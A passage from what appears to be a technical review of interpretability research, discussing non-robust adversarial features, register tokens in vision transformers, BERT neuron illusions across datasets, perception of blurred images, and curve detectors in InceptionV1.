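where L is the classification error, t the target class, y the true class and fᵢ one of the ten other networks. These perturbations fooled f 99.3 per cent of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for ordinary perturbations. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment, with a size limit of 2.5. After training on ordinary perturbations, a new network classified 33.2 per cent of test photographs correctly. After training on his special ones, it classified only 2.8 per cent correctly and gave 70.8 per cent the class that the rule would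 assign, so it had learned from the visible content.

Nakkiran also built a case in which only overfitting could make a network sensitive to small pixel changes. His images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. He trained a network until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. It then changed its answer on almost every test image when he altered the pixels by 0.01. After a single pass through the training data, the network had still been robust.

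Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing faults such as overfitting would not remove every adversarial example. Their experiments and Nakkiran's are compatible, but Nakkiran's result means that researchers can't assume an imperceptible pattern is useful just because it changes a network's output.

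In another comment, Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn to classify ordinary images by training on another network's mistakes, without any perturbations. This suggests that the relabelled images may pass on whatever the first network has learned. Ilyas and his co-authors agreed, but pointed out that the new network could not do well on real photographs unless what it learned from the first was useful. They gave the example of a classifier that labels a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A network trained on that mistake learns the same association, which helps it recognise frogs.

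In the comment most relevant to optimised images, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer discussed networks that classify correctly after training on only the high-frequency part of images. Fine detail in photographs therefore contains information about the class that a network can use. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis of the debate, suggests that people may fail to recognise non-robust features because they cannot grasp high-frequency patterns spread across a whole image.

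### Optimised images from adversarially trained networks

If classifiers use patterns that people can't see, unconstrained optimised images should contain many of them, because nothing in the search favours visible patterns. To check this, a researcher can keep the search the same and change the network. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, did so with two versions of the classifier ResNet-50. They trained one normally and the other by *adversarial training*, which repeatedly finds the small perturbation that raises the error most on each training image and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed image:

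minimise over the weights: average of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

They then maximised the activations of units in the last layer before the output, without a regulariser. In the normal network, the activations rose, but the images often still looked like their starting points or contained patterns that meant nothing to a person. The adversarially trained network produced images with recognisable objects and textures. A given unit produced the same concept whether the search started from noise or a photograph, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

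In another experiment, Engstrom and colleagues changed one photograph until its activations in that layer nearly matched those of a second, unrelated photograph. The result often still looked like the first photograph when they used the normal network, but it looked like the second when they used the adversarially trained one. Small changes to the first photograph were enough to get a close match in the normal network, while the adversarially trained network required changes much larger than the perturbations used in its training.

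The architecture and the search were the same, so the difference between the pictures must come from the weights. Much of the apparent noise in a picture of a normal network therefore shows something the network responds to. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that regularising optimised images hides features that are meaningful to the network, and that researchers can't get explanations that are both faithful and easy to understand unless they also change how they train networks.

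Adversarial training also adds assumptions, but it builds them into the network instead of the picture. The researcher decides which changes the network should ignore, and usually chooses small ones that people ignore too. The resulting clean picture is faithful to the adversarially trained network, which is different from the normal one. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network used by Ilyas and colleagues had an accuracy of 90.8 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent for the normal one. Researchers who want to understand GoogLeNet as it is still have to deal with its fine patterns.

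The comparison also doesn't show that all these patterns help the network classify photographs. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small perturbations of any kind, including useless ones like Nakkiran's. Some artefacts also remain after adversarial training. In the *Distill* discussion, Reiichiro Nakano used an adversarially trained network to copy the style of one picture onto another and noticed checkerboard patterns, which *Discussion and Author Responses* mentions.

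### High-norm patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers have a different kind of apparent noise. They represent each patch of an image as a *token*, a list of numbers that every layer updates. An extra token, CLS, summarises the whole image. In each *attention* step, every token takes in information from the others in proportions that add up to 1. Researchers often plot how much CLS takes from each patch as a heat map. For DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, the map often highlights the main object. The map for its successor, DINOv2, also has bright specks scattered over the background.

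*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced the specks to tokens with an unusually large *norm*, the square root of the sum of a token's squared values. In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37 per cent had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They occurred at patches that looked very similar to their neighbours, often in plain areas of background.

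Darcet and colleagues used *probes*, simple models trained to predict a property from a network's activations, to find out what the tokens contained. Each probe received only one token as input.

| Property to predict | Accuracy from ordinary tokens | Accuracy from high-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
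| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| Type of flower | 59.5% | 99.6% |

Probes were also worse at reconstructing a patch's pixels from high-norm tokens than from other tokens. The high-norm tokens had therefore lost much of the information about their own patch, but they contained a lot about the whole image. For example, a probe could identify an aircraft from the token for a patch of empty sky elsewhere in the photograph.

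Darcet and colleagues proposed that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. If so, a network given other tokens for this purpose should stop reusing the patch tokens. They added a few extra tokens, called *registers*, which do not correspond to any part of the image and which the network discards at the end. They trained three kinds of vision transformer with and without registers, and the high-norm patches disappeared from all three when registers were added. One register was enough to remove the visible specks.

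The effect on performance varied. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent. On one set of photographs, LOST, a method that locates objects from a network's features without labels, improved from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 per cent with DeiT-III, a network trained on labelled images. LOST's score fell from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent with OpenCLIP, a network trained on images and captions, even though the high-norm patches had gone.

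### Moving the high-norm patches

A network trained with registers is a new network, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about what the high-norm tokens did in the old one. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, intervened in already trained networks. In one version of OpenCLIP, the high-norm tokens appear after layer 6. They compared the units in that layer and found fewer than ten with consistently high activations at these tokens. They call such units *register neurons*.

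As the model processed an image, the researchers copied each register neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation everywhere else to zero. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, and they could arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. The same intervention on random neurons had little effect. When they set the register neurons to zero without moving the activations, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20 per cent. When they moved the activations to an extra token outside the image, accuracy stayed at its original 71.3 per cent.

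The extra token works as a register that needs no training. With DINOv2, it raised LOST's score from 32.2 to 53.8 per cent, close to the 56.2 per cent for a version trained with registers. With OpenCLIP, the score rose by only 0.1 points. Jiang and colleagues also tested how well the heat maps separated objects from the background. For DINOv2, the average overlap with the correct outlines was 38.3 per cent without registers, 38.9 per cent with the extra token and 33.9 per cent with trained registers. The maps from the model with trained registers were less accurate by this measure, although they looked cleaner.

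Jiang and colleagues also used the intervention to confirm that high-norm tokens lose their local information. CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP imitates, can misclassify an object if someone writes a misleading word on it, which happened in 50.5 per cent of test images. When they moved the high-norm tokens onto the writing, the rate fell to 7.5 per cent, about the same as when they covered the writing in the image itself.

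Jiang and colleagues argue that the role of register neurons does not depend on the image's content, and that correlating their activations with image features can't reveal it. Someone who studied these neurons one at a time could easily misinterpret them. Their top dataset examples would probably show patches of sky, wall or grass, so "plain background" would seem a good name, and it might even have high specificity.

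### Storage or spare attention

Researchers still disagree about why high-norm tokens form. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to these tokens in DINOv2, describes a more recent explanation based on attention. A token's attention weights must add up to 1, so its attention has to go somewhere even when the other tokens contain no useful information. A few tokens may absorb this spare attention. Language models have similar tokens, called *attention sinks*.

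The probes support the storage explanation, but they show only that a token contains information about the whole image, not that later layers use it. Jiang and colleagues report that the high-norm tokens are essential but that a bias in the attention step can replace them. If the same bias works for every image, the network apparently doesn't need the image-specific information in these tokens, which favours the attention explanation. Both explanations could be true, since a token that receives a lot of attention is a convenient place to store information.

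*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) repeated the analysis on DINO, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. It confirmed several of the original claims but found that some did not hold for every model. It also changed the definition of high-norm tokens to the top 2 per cent in each model, so every model has some, including DINO, in which Darcet and colleagues found no separate group of high norms. A difference between models in this study may therefore mean only that the top 2 per cent are unusual in some models and ordinary in others.

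Registers contain general information about an image but little detail, so *YARD* (2026) uses them to give a vision-language model a vague version of an image. Comparing the model's predictions from the vague and normal versions helps reduce descriptions of things that are not in the image.

### Removing a pattern and isolating it

Ilyas and colleagues measured what a network could learn from an isolated pattern alone, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured what a network lost when they removed a pattern. These tests can give different results when an image contains the same information in two forms.

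Non-robust features are enough to classify many photographs in CIFAR-10, but a network trained without them seems to do almost as well. Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. They changed unrelated images until that network's activations matched those for the original images. A new network, trained normally on these images, was 85.4 per cent accurate, about ten points below normal. But when they made the images with a normal network, which also uses non-robust features, accuracy was still only 87.7 per cent. Most of the loss therefore came from rebuilding the images, and removing non-robust features lowered accuracy by only about two more points.

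Setting units to zero in a trained network can produce activations unlike any that later layers received in training, so accuracy may fall even if the units did nothing useful. Jiang and colleagues' extra token helps to rule out this explanation. The register neurons were at zero on every patch in both conditions, but accuracy fell only when the extra token didn't carry their activations either.

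Researchers could test the fine patterns in optimised images of GoogLeNet units by removing them and by isolating them. For the first test, they could filter the patterns' frequencies out of photographs and measure how much a unit's activation changes, using an equally large random change as a control. For the second, they could add the patterns faintly to unrelated photographs, label each photograph with the class that its pattern favours, and train a new network on these images. If filtering barely affected the unit and the new network learned nothing, blurring the optimised image would probably be harmless. If filtering sharply reduced the unit's activation, a blurred image would leave out part of what the unit responds to in photographs.

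## Two explanations adopted too early: a dog-head unit and BERT neurons

A noise-free picture can still lead a researcher to mislabel a unit. A clean optimised image of one GoogLeNet unit nearly leads to this mistake, and sentences that strongly activate neurons in the language model BERT did lead to it.

### One image of unit 143

*Feature Visualization* includes a single optimised image of unit 143 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a. The image contains eyes, and all its curved edges bend downwards, like the top of a head. Someone who saw only this image might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads.

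Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. The images still had the texture of fur, so the researchers broadened their interpretation from heads to fur. They checked dataset examples, which broadly fitted this interpretation. One example was a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

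The unit presumably does respond to dogs' heads, so the first image was accurate, but it didn't show which parts of the head were unnecessary for the response. The researchers present the dog-head reading as one a viewer might infer, so the case illustrates a mistake they avoided.

### How the diversity term works

To make the images differ, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a *diversity term* to the score that the search tries to raise. It takes two steps to compute. The first is to make a *Gram matrix* for each image, a table with one entry for every pair of channels in a layer:

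Gᵢⱼ = sum over all positions of aᵢ × aⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of channel i at a given position. An entry is large if both channels are strongly active in the same places, wherever in the image those places are. The second step compares the Gram matrices of every two images, a and b, by their *cosine similarity*:

diversity = − sum over all a and all b ≠ a of (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖)

The formula treats each matrix as one long list of numbers. The dot product in the numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The division removes the effect of overall size. The similarity is 1 when the lists are proportional. Because of the minus sign, the score rises as the images become less alike.

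Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for fur and one for eyes, and an image has only two positions.

| Image | Fur channel | Eye channel | Gram matrix as a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fur, eye on the right | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| B: fur, eye on the left | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| C: fur only | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

Images A and B have the same Gram matrix, so their similarity is 1. The sum counts the pair twice, which gives a diversity of −2, so moving the eye does not improve the score. Images A and C have a similarity of 4 / (2√7), or about 0.76, which gives a diversity of −1.51. Replacing B with C therefore adds 0.49 to the score. The search will remove the eye from one image if the unit barely responds to eyes, but will keep it if removing it lowers the unit's activation by more than 0.49.

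The method has a fault, which follows from the same numbers. If the search starts with two copies of image C, adding an eye to one of them also gains 0.49, even if eyes have no effect on the unit's activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that rewarding differences between images can make unrelated things, such as eyes, appear as artefacts. Something that disappears from a set of diverse images is therefore better evidence than something that appears in it, as long as the activation stays high. The case for fur in unit 143 is fairly strong by this standard, because it rests largely on images from which the eyes disappeared.

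The term can also make images differ in unnatural ways. One might want the diverse images for the ball unit in mixed5a to separate footballs clearly from golf balls and tennis balls, but they did not. An earlier method by Wei and colleagues recorded a network's activations over the whole training set, grouped them into clusters and optimised an image for the centre of each cluster. This can separate the kinds more naturally, but may be less helpful for predicting what the network will do with different data. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had tried starting each search from a different photograph, with limited success, according to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

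### Unit 55 has no broader name

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert applied the diversity term to unit 55 in mixed4e, the polysemantic unit described earlier, and got cats, foxes and cars. A broader name covered all the images for unit 143, but no such name is available for unit 55. The researchers took this as a sign that single units are not necessarily the right pieces for understanding a network.

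A broader name should predict which new inputs will activate the unit. If unit 55 responded to cats, foxes and cars because they all have a pair of round, shiny spots at the front, it should also respond to owls and some electrical sockets. The fur-texture reading of unit 143 passes a similar test, because it explains the unit's response to the spoon.

### Neuron 221 and its three meanings

Dataset examples, like optimised images, can lead researchers to name a unit too early. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) worked only with dataset examples. They gave 624,712 sentences to a standard version of BERT, without training it further, and recorded the final layer's output for each sentence's summary token, CLS. They treated each of the 768 numbers in this output as the activation of one neuron.

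They then sorted the sentences by how strongly each one activated a given neuron. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning, but that meaning depended on the source of the sentences.

| Source | Number of sentences | Examples that strongly activated neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Historical events, in sentences that begin with a date |
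| Online novels | 198,085 | A character taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

The fourth dataset was a random sample of 203,736 items from Wikipedia. A researcher with only the Quora questions could reasonably have called 221 a song neuron, and nothing in them would have contradicted the name. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran pilot experiments on a single dataset, which suggested clear meanings for many neurons, but many of those meanings disappeared when they tried a second dataset.

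To find out how common this was, they set up an annotation task. An annotator saw ten sentences from one dataset and marked any pattern the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or an aspect of form like length. The ten sentences were either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or a random selection. Annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not how they had been chosen. Two people annotated each set.

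| Ten sentences from | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron's top examples | 20 of 25 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| A random direction's top examples | 27 of 33 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| A random selection | 4 of 29 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns in the top examples were also stronger. When annotators found a pattern in a set, it fitted an average of 6.8 sentences out of ten for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for random selections. So the patterns they saw in the top examples were mostly real. But when Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's annotations across the four datasets, they counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

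Random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as single neurons, unlike in GoogLeNet. This result is as important as the change of meaning, because it means that a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the neuron has a special role.

The annotators knew the source of each set, so they may have described similar patterns differently when one came from a novel and the other from Wikipedia, which would raise the count of distinct patterns. The experiment also covers only the CLS output of one model's final layer in detail. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the same thing happens there, but they leave other models and the outputs for individual words to later work.

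### Why the datasets disagree

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language. They found that a simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's output, so the datasets occupy largely separate regions of BERT's output space.

Suppose the output has two numbers instead of 768. The second is near 4 for every Quora question and near −4 for every Wikipedia passage. A researcher studies the first number, which is the neuron's activation. The top Quora question might be at (5, 4) and the top Wikipedia passage at (5, −4). They activate the neuron equally, but they are far apart, and their topics may be unrelated.

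When the researchers compared the top ten sentences from each pair of datasets, however, the ranges of activations overlapped in only 38 per cent of the comparisons. In the other 62 per cent, all ten sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other. A dataset's top activations can therefore lie in the middle of a neuron's full range, and a researcher who has only that dataset can't tell.

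Separate regions explain why the patterns differ, but not why patterns appear at all. The second proposed cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. If the sentence furthest along some direction is about a song, its neighbours are probably about songs too, and several of them may also be in the top ten. The top ten then have a clear theme even if moving along the direction does not generally lead to more songs.

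To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed each top sentence's dot products with its ten nearest neighbours and with the other top sentences. They made a histogram of each set of values and divided the area the two histograms shared by the total area they covered. For example, histograms with counts of 6, 4, 0 and 0, 4, 6 share 4 out of 16, which gives a score of 0.25. A high score means the top sentences are about as close to each other as near neighbours are.

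The average score was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without one (p = 0.0004). Directions with a pattern scored higher in all four datasets, though the difference was not significant at the 0.05 level in the two from Wikipedia. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come mainly from such local clusters. That conclusion seems too strong, because both scores are very low on a scale that runs to 1, but the test does show that closeness and readable patterns go together.

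A few unusual sentences also recur in the top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and a request for songs like one by Noel Gallagher was in the top ten for 40. The 1 per cent of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others filled 48 per cent of all the top-ten places. The questions about songs at the top of neuron 221's list may therefore reflect the Quora dataset more than what the neuron responds to. But outliers can't be the whole explanation, because the changes of meaning persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1 per cent and then 10 per cent.

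The third cause is the annotators, six people who reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction. Both annotators found a pattern in 14 per cent of the random selections. Some of the patterns were probably coincidental or imagined, but this can't explain the much higher rate in the top examples.

### What stays the same across datasets

BERT's neurons may still have stable meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a network might represent a concept. A *global concept* becomes more common along a direction, whatever the starting point. A *dataset-level concept* does so only within one dataset's region. A *local concept* is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own.

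They looked for the first two by counting words. For each neuron, they sorted a dataset's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one group to the next. They did this for 915 words and other tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every dataset. In a single dataset, between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady change, but only 1.9 per cent did so in all four datasets.

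By chance, a word would change steadily across five groups 1.7 per cent of the time, because 2 of the 120 possible orders are steady. The similar figure of 1.9 per cent is for steady change in four datasets at once, which would happen about once in 13 million cases if the orders were random and independent. So some global directions exist, though most steady changes in any one dataset did not carry over to all the others.

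The items that changed steadily for the most neurons were the quotation mark, "can", "is" and "are". These are much less vivid than songs or battles, and a researcher would probably not notice them in a list of ten sentences. Each sentence involves several concepts, so the top ten may share a theme that is not the one the neuron represents. A direction may also combine several concepts. If it combined ten, the top ten sentences might include one example of each and seem unrelated.

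### First guesses about blurred pictures

In both cases the researchers changed their minds when new evidence arrived. Psychologists have found that this can be difficult even with simple pictures. In 1964 Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed viewers eight colour slides that started out of focus and gradually sharpened over 13, 35 or 122 seconds. The slides started at one of three levels of blur and stopped at the same final focus, at which most people would still not recognise the picture. Viewers who had started with a more blurred picture were less likely to identify it at that point.

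Bruner and Potter also compared people who watched pictures become clearer with people who watched them blur. *Object identification in preschool children and adults* (Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff, 2005) reports that the first group did far worse. Bruner and Potter suggested that viewers form wrong guesses while the picture is unclear and keep them until something obviously contradicts them.

The basic effect has held up fairly well. Two studies from 1946 and 1951 had already found it, and Bernstein and colleagues found it in three-, four- and five-year-olds as well as in adults. They degraded line drawings by blurring, shrinking, cropping or adding noise. With all four methods, viewers in every age group who started from a worse picture needed, on average, a clearer one to recognise the drawing. But viewers who started from the better picture also saw each step for 1.2 seconds instead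 of 0.6, because the experimenters kept the total viewing time equal. This may have made the effect look larger.

The explanation is less certain. Frederiksen (1965), in *The Role of Cognitive Factors in the Recognition of Ambiguous Visual Stimuli*, recorded how many guesses people made while pictures were still very blurred. Those who made many early guesses were more likely to recognise the pictures early, and he thought this cast doubt on the idea that wrong guesses interfere. But he was comparing different people, and some may be better at making sense of unclear pictures. They would then guess more and succeed sooner, even though each wrong guess could still slow them down.

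Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Object Recognition’s Garden Path*, looked at the guesses more directly. In their first experiment, 40 students saw 30 line drawings at up to five levels of blur and could write down a guess each time. The probability of a correct answer was 0.44 after a wrong guess and 0.43 after no guess. Guessing therefore seemed to make no difference, unless the students who wrote nothing had guessed silently.

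They propose that the damage happens earlier, when a viewer decides which parts of a picture belong together and which are background. For example, students often saw a drawing of two suitcases as a camera, with the smaller suitcase as the lens. Once someone has merged two objects into one, every guess will be wrong. This would also explain why Snodgrass and Hirshman found no significant reduction in the delay in 1991 when they told people after each guess whether it was right.

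Blurring leaves broad shapes that are easy to group wrongly, so Rohrlich and colleagues predicted that it would interfere more with recognition than showing scattered fragments of a sharp picture. In their experiments, the delay in recognition after blurring persisted for up to 105 seconds while people looked at other pictures. Fragments caused no significant delay (p = 0.20), although overall recognition was also somewhat lower in that experiment.

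These experiments tested how people perceive everyday objects. None used optimised images or other visualisations of a network, so they don't show whether the effect carries over. It might not, because a blurred slide has a right answer that becomes obvious once the picture is sharp, whereas an optimised image may never resolve into anything, and researchers can study it for as long as they like. But the regularisers described earlier remove fine detail and keep broad shapes, and Rohrlich and colleagues found the strongest interference under those conditions.

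An experiment could settle this by showing one group the single image of unit 143 before the diverse images, showing a second group only the diverse images, and asking both to predict which photographs activate the unit. If the first group did worse, the early image would have interfered. If the cause were the way people had grouped the shapes, asking researchers not to name a unit too soon would not help much, and starting with several different images would work better.

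### Rival readings, weaker activations and a second dataset

Having more than one interpretation of a picture helps mainly when the interpretations predict different activations. Three interpretations would fit the first optimised image for unit 143.

| Photograph | "Tops of dogs' heads" | "Fur" | "Texture and colour like fur" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog's face | High | High | High |
| A close-up of a dog's back | Low | High | High |
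| A spoon with a fur-like surface | Low | Low | High |

A dog's face doesn't help us choose between the readings, however strongly it activates the unit. The spoon favours the last reading, though a single photograph is weak evidence. Writing the readings down in advance also makes it easier to return to one after rejecting it. *The proactive brain and the fate of dead hypotheses* predicts that the brain suppresses a rejected first guess about an image, making it harder to recall for a while, though this is a theoretical proposal.

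A second habit is to look at weaker activations as well as the highest. Ten sentences are only 0.006 per cent of the 164,246 from Quora, and a name that fits all ten may fit few of the others that activate the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the global directions only because their word counts used every sentence. The fairest way to check weaker activations is to label examples without knowing how strongly they activate the unit, as researchers later did for curve detectors. Mismatches at moderate or high activations are stronger evidence against a name, because under superposition a weak activation may be interference from another feature.

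Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. This matters for images too, because a collection of animal photographs without any cars would probably make unit 55 look as if it detects only cat and fox faces. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) discusses a related concern, that simplified versions of models can also mislead researchers.

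The second dataset should be as different from the first as possible. In the word counts, the two Wikipedia datasets agreed more often than any other pair, with a steady change in both for 10.9 per cent of combinations, compared with 7.4 per cent for the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering passages. A name that still fits on a second Wikipedia sample has therefore passed an easier test than one that still fits on fiction.

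A researcher can also combine the datasets and sort all the sentences by activation, to see whether the top examples from one source activate the neuron only moderately compared with those from another. A name that fits just one source may still be worth keeping if it states that restriction. For example, "responds to questions about the meaning of songs" is wrong as a description of neuron 221, but it may fairly describe what activates the neuron most among questions on Quora.

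## Curve detectors: one explanation tested in several ways

Curve detectors are probably the best-studied units in InceptionV1, according to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024). Much of what researchers know about them comes from a 2020 study by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. The study examined ten units in the layer mixed3b, each of which responds most to curves at a particular angle. The experiments that needed manual work used only one of them, unit 379, written as 3b:379.

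Cammarata and colleagues chose curves partly to persuade sceptics who doubted that units represent properties a person could name. Most researchers already accepted that the first layers of image classifiers detect edges, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, so the researchers could test the units on images they controlled completely. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

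### Four claims about one unit

Researchers can fairly easily show that images contain a curve when they strongly activate unit 379. Cammarata and colleagues suspected that people who disagreed about whether the unit "detects curves" had stronger claims in mind, so they distinguished four such claims.

| Claim | What it means for unit 379 | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves activate the unit, not something that tends to accompany curves | Optimised images, attribution |
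| Generality | It responds to curves of many sizes, whatever their colour, brightness or texture | Drawn curves |
| Purity | It has no meaningful second function | Diverse optimised images, photographs from the whole activation range, drawn angles |
| Family | Together with the other curve units, it covers all orientations | Rotated photographs, drawn curves |

An explanation of a unit can pass one test and fail another. The claim that unit 55 in mixed4e detects cat faces passes the test of causality but fails the test of purity, because the fronts of cars also activate the unit.

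### Optimised images and clocks

Every image optimised to activate the curve units showed curves, even when the researchers added the diversity term. This is evidence that curves cause the units to activate, and that no other kind of input activates them about as strongly. But a unit could still respond weakly to something unrelated to curves.

To check for this, Cammarata and colleagues looked at the unit's value just before the network's last operation on it, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This value averaged about −200 across the dataset and was positive in only 11 per cent of cases. Among the positive values, higher ones became exponentially rarer. The researchers then sampled images at random from each level:

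- The highest values came from curves like the one in the optimised image.
- Weak positive values came from imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly rotated.
- Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs.
- The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred orientation.

Many of the images with the highest activations were photographs of clocks, so "clock detector" would also have fitted the top examples. To rule it out, the researchers used *attribution*, which divides an activation among the things that contributed to it. Before negative values become zero, the activation of a unit in mixed3b is a constant plus a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, mixed3a:

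value = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Each product of a weight and an activation is therefore an exact contribution to the total. Suppose b is −10 and a clock activates three units in mixed3a. The first responds to small curves at the right angle and contributes 4 × 6 = 24. The second responds to lines and contributes 1 × 3 = 3. The third responds to opposing curves and contributes −5 × 1 = −5. The total, including b, is 12, and it would be negative without the first unit.

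For each photograph, Cammarata and colleagues made an optimised image from all the contributions, ignoring their signs so that the image also showed what lowered the activation. These images indicated that the curves in the photographs were responsible for the activation. But the method goes back only one layer and relies on optimised images to show what the units in mixed3a respond to, so a mistake about those units would also affect this result. Drawn curves give more independent evidence against the clock explanation, because they activate the unit without a clock.

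### Labelling 800 images blind

Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated unit 379. He took a fixed number of images from each 100-wide band of activations. An ordinary random sample of 800 images would have included only about 88 that activated the unit, and hardly any that activated it strongly.

He used four labels. A "curve" crossed most of the image at an orientation similar to the one in the optimised image. An "imperfect curve" had at least one significant defect, such as an angle interrupting the arc. An "opposing curve" was more than 45 degrees off the orientation in the optimised image, and an "unrelated" image had no curve. The groups separated clearly when the researchers compared the labels with the activations.

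Still, many images that activated the unit had the label "unrelated". Attribution showed faint curves in many of them. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could not tell whether a faint curve was really there. The researchers suggest that the unit detects curves better than a person does in these cases.

This suggestion has weaker support than the labels. The researchers used attribution after they knew the labels and activations disagreed, and the method builds its pictures from units that mostly respond to lines and curves, so it might show a faint curve in almost any image. A fairer check would be to give a second, rested person the disputed images mixed with similar ones that did not activate the unit. Blinding prevented Cammarata from seeing curves just because he knew the activation was high, but he was the only labeller, so his own idea of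 a curve affects all the results.

### Counting images and weighting them by activation

Unit 379 can look like a poor or a good curve detector, depending on how the researcher adds up the labels. Suppose a researcher records a unit's activations on 1,000 images, 50 of which contain curves.

| Activation | Images | Images with curves | Total activation | Activation from images with curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
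| 0 | 900 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| 5 | 15 | 9 | 75 | 45 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 255 | 153 |

The unit is active on 100 images, but only 22 of them contain curves. It misses 28 of the 50 images with curves, so its sensitivity as a curve detector is 44 per cent. However, images with curves produce 153 of the 255 units of activation, or 60 per cent. The five images with the highest activations produce 39 per cent of the total.

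Cammarata and colleagues found the same contrast in the real unit. Strong activations were too rare to see on a plot of activation frequency, and most of the images that counted as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all. They therefore multiplied each activation x by its frequency, p(x), to get its contribution to the average activation, x · p(x). Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of this average.

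Weighting by activation is reasonable because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so an activation of 20 has twenty times the direct effect of an activation of 1. It may understate the importance of high activations, since pooling in later layers often discards all but the highest.

But 55 per cent is well short of purity. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. For curves to account for 90 per cent of the activation, more than three-quarters of the other 45 per cent would have to come from curves that Cammarata missed or mislabelled. That is possible, but it is hard to say how likely without an estimate of his error rate. The researchers did not plot precision against recall (specificity against sensitivity, in the terms used here), because errors among the huge number of images with little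 or no activation could dominate the estimate of sensitivity.

### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

To test the claim that the curve units form a family, Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that activated one of the units and recorded all the units' activations at each angle. This gave them a set of *tuning curves*, a standard tool in the neuroscience of vision. Each unit's activation rose and fell in a roughly bell-shaped curve around its preferred orientation. As one unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose, so the units seem to respond to rotated versions of the same thing.

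Photographs vary in too many ways to test each property separately, so the researchers also drew curves by computer. They varied the orientation and curvature, and plotted the activation for each combination. The most effective drawings raised activations to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. (The frequency of high activations falls off exponentially, so extreme values are less surprising than in a bell-shaped distribution.) These drawings had an orientation and curvature like those in the optimised image. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference.

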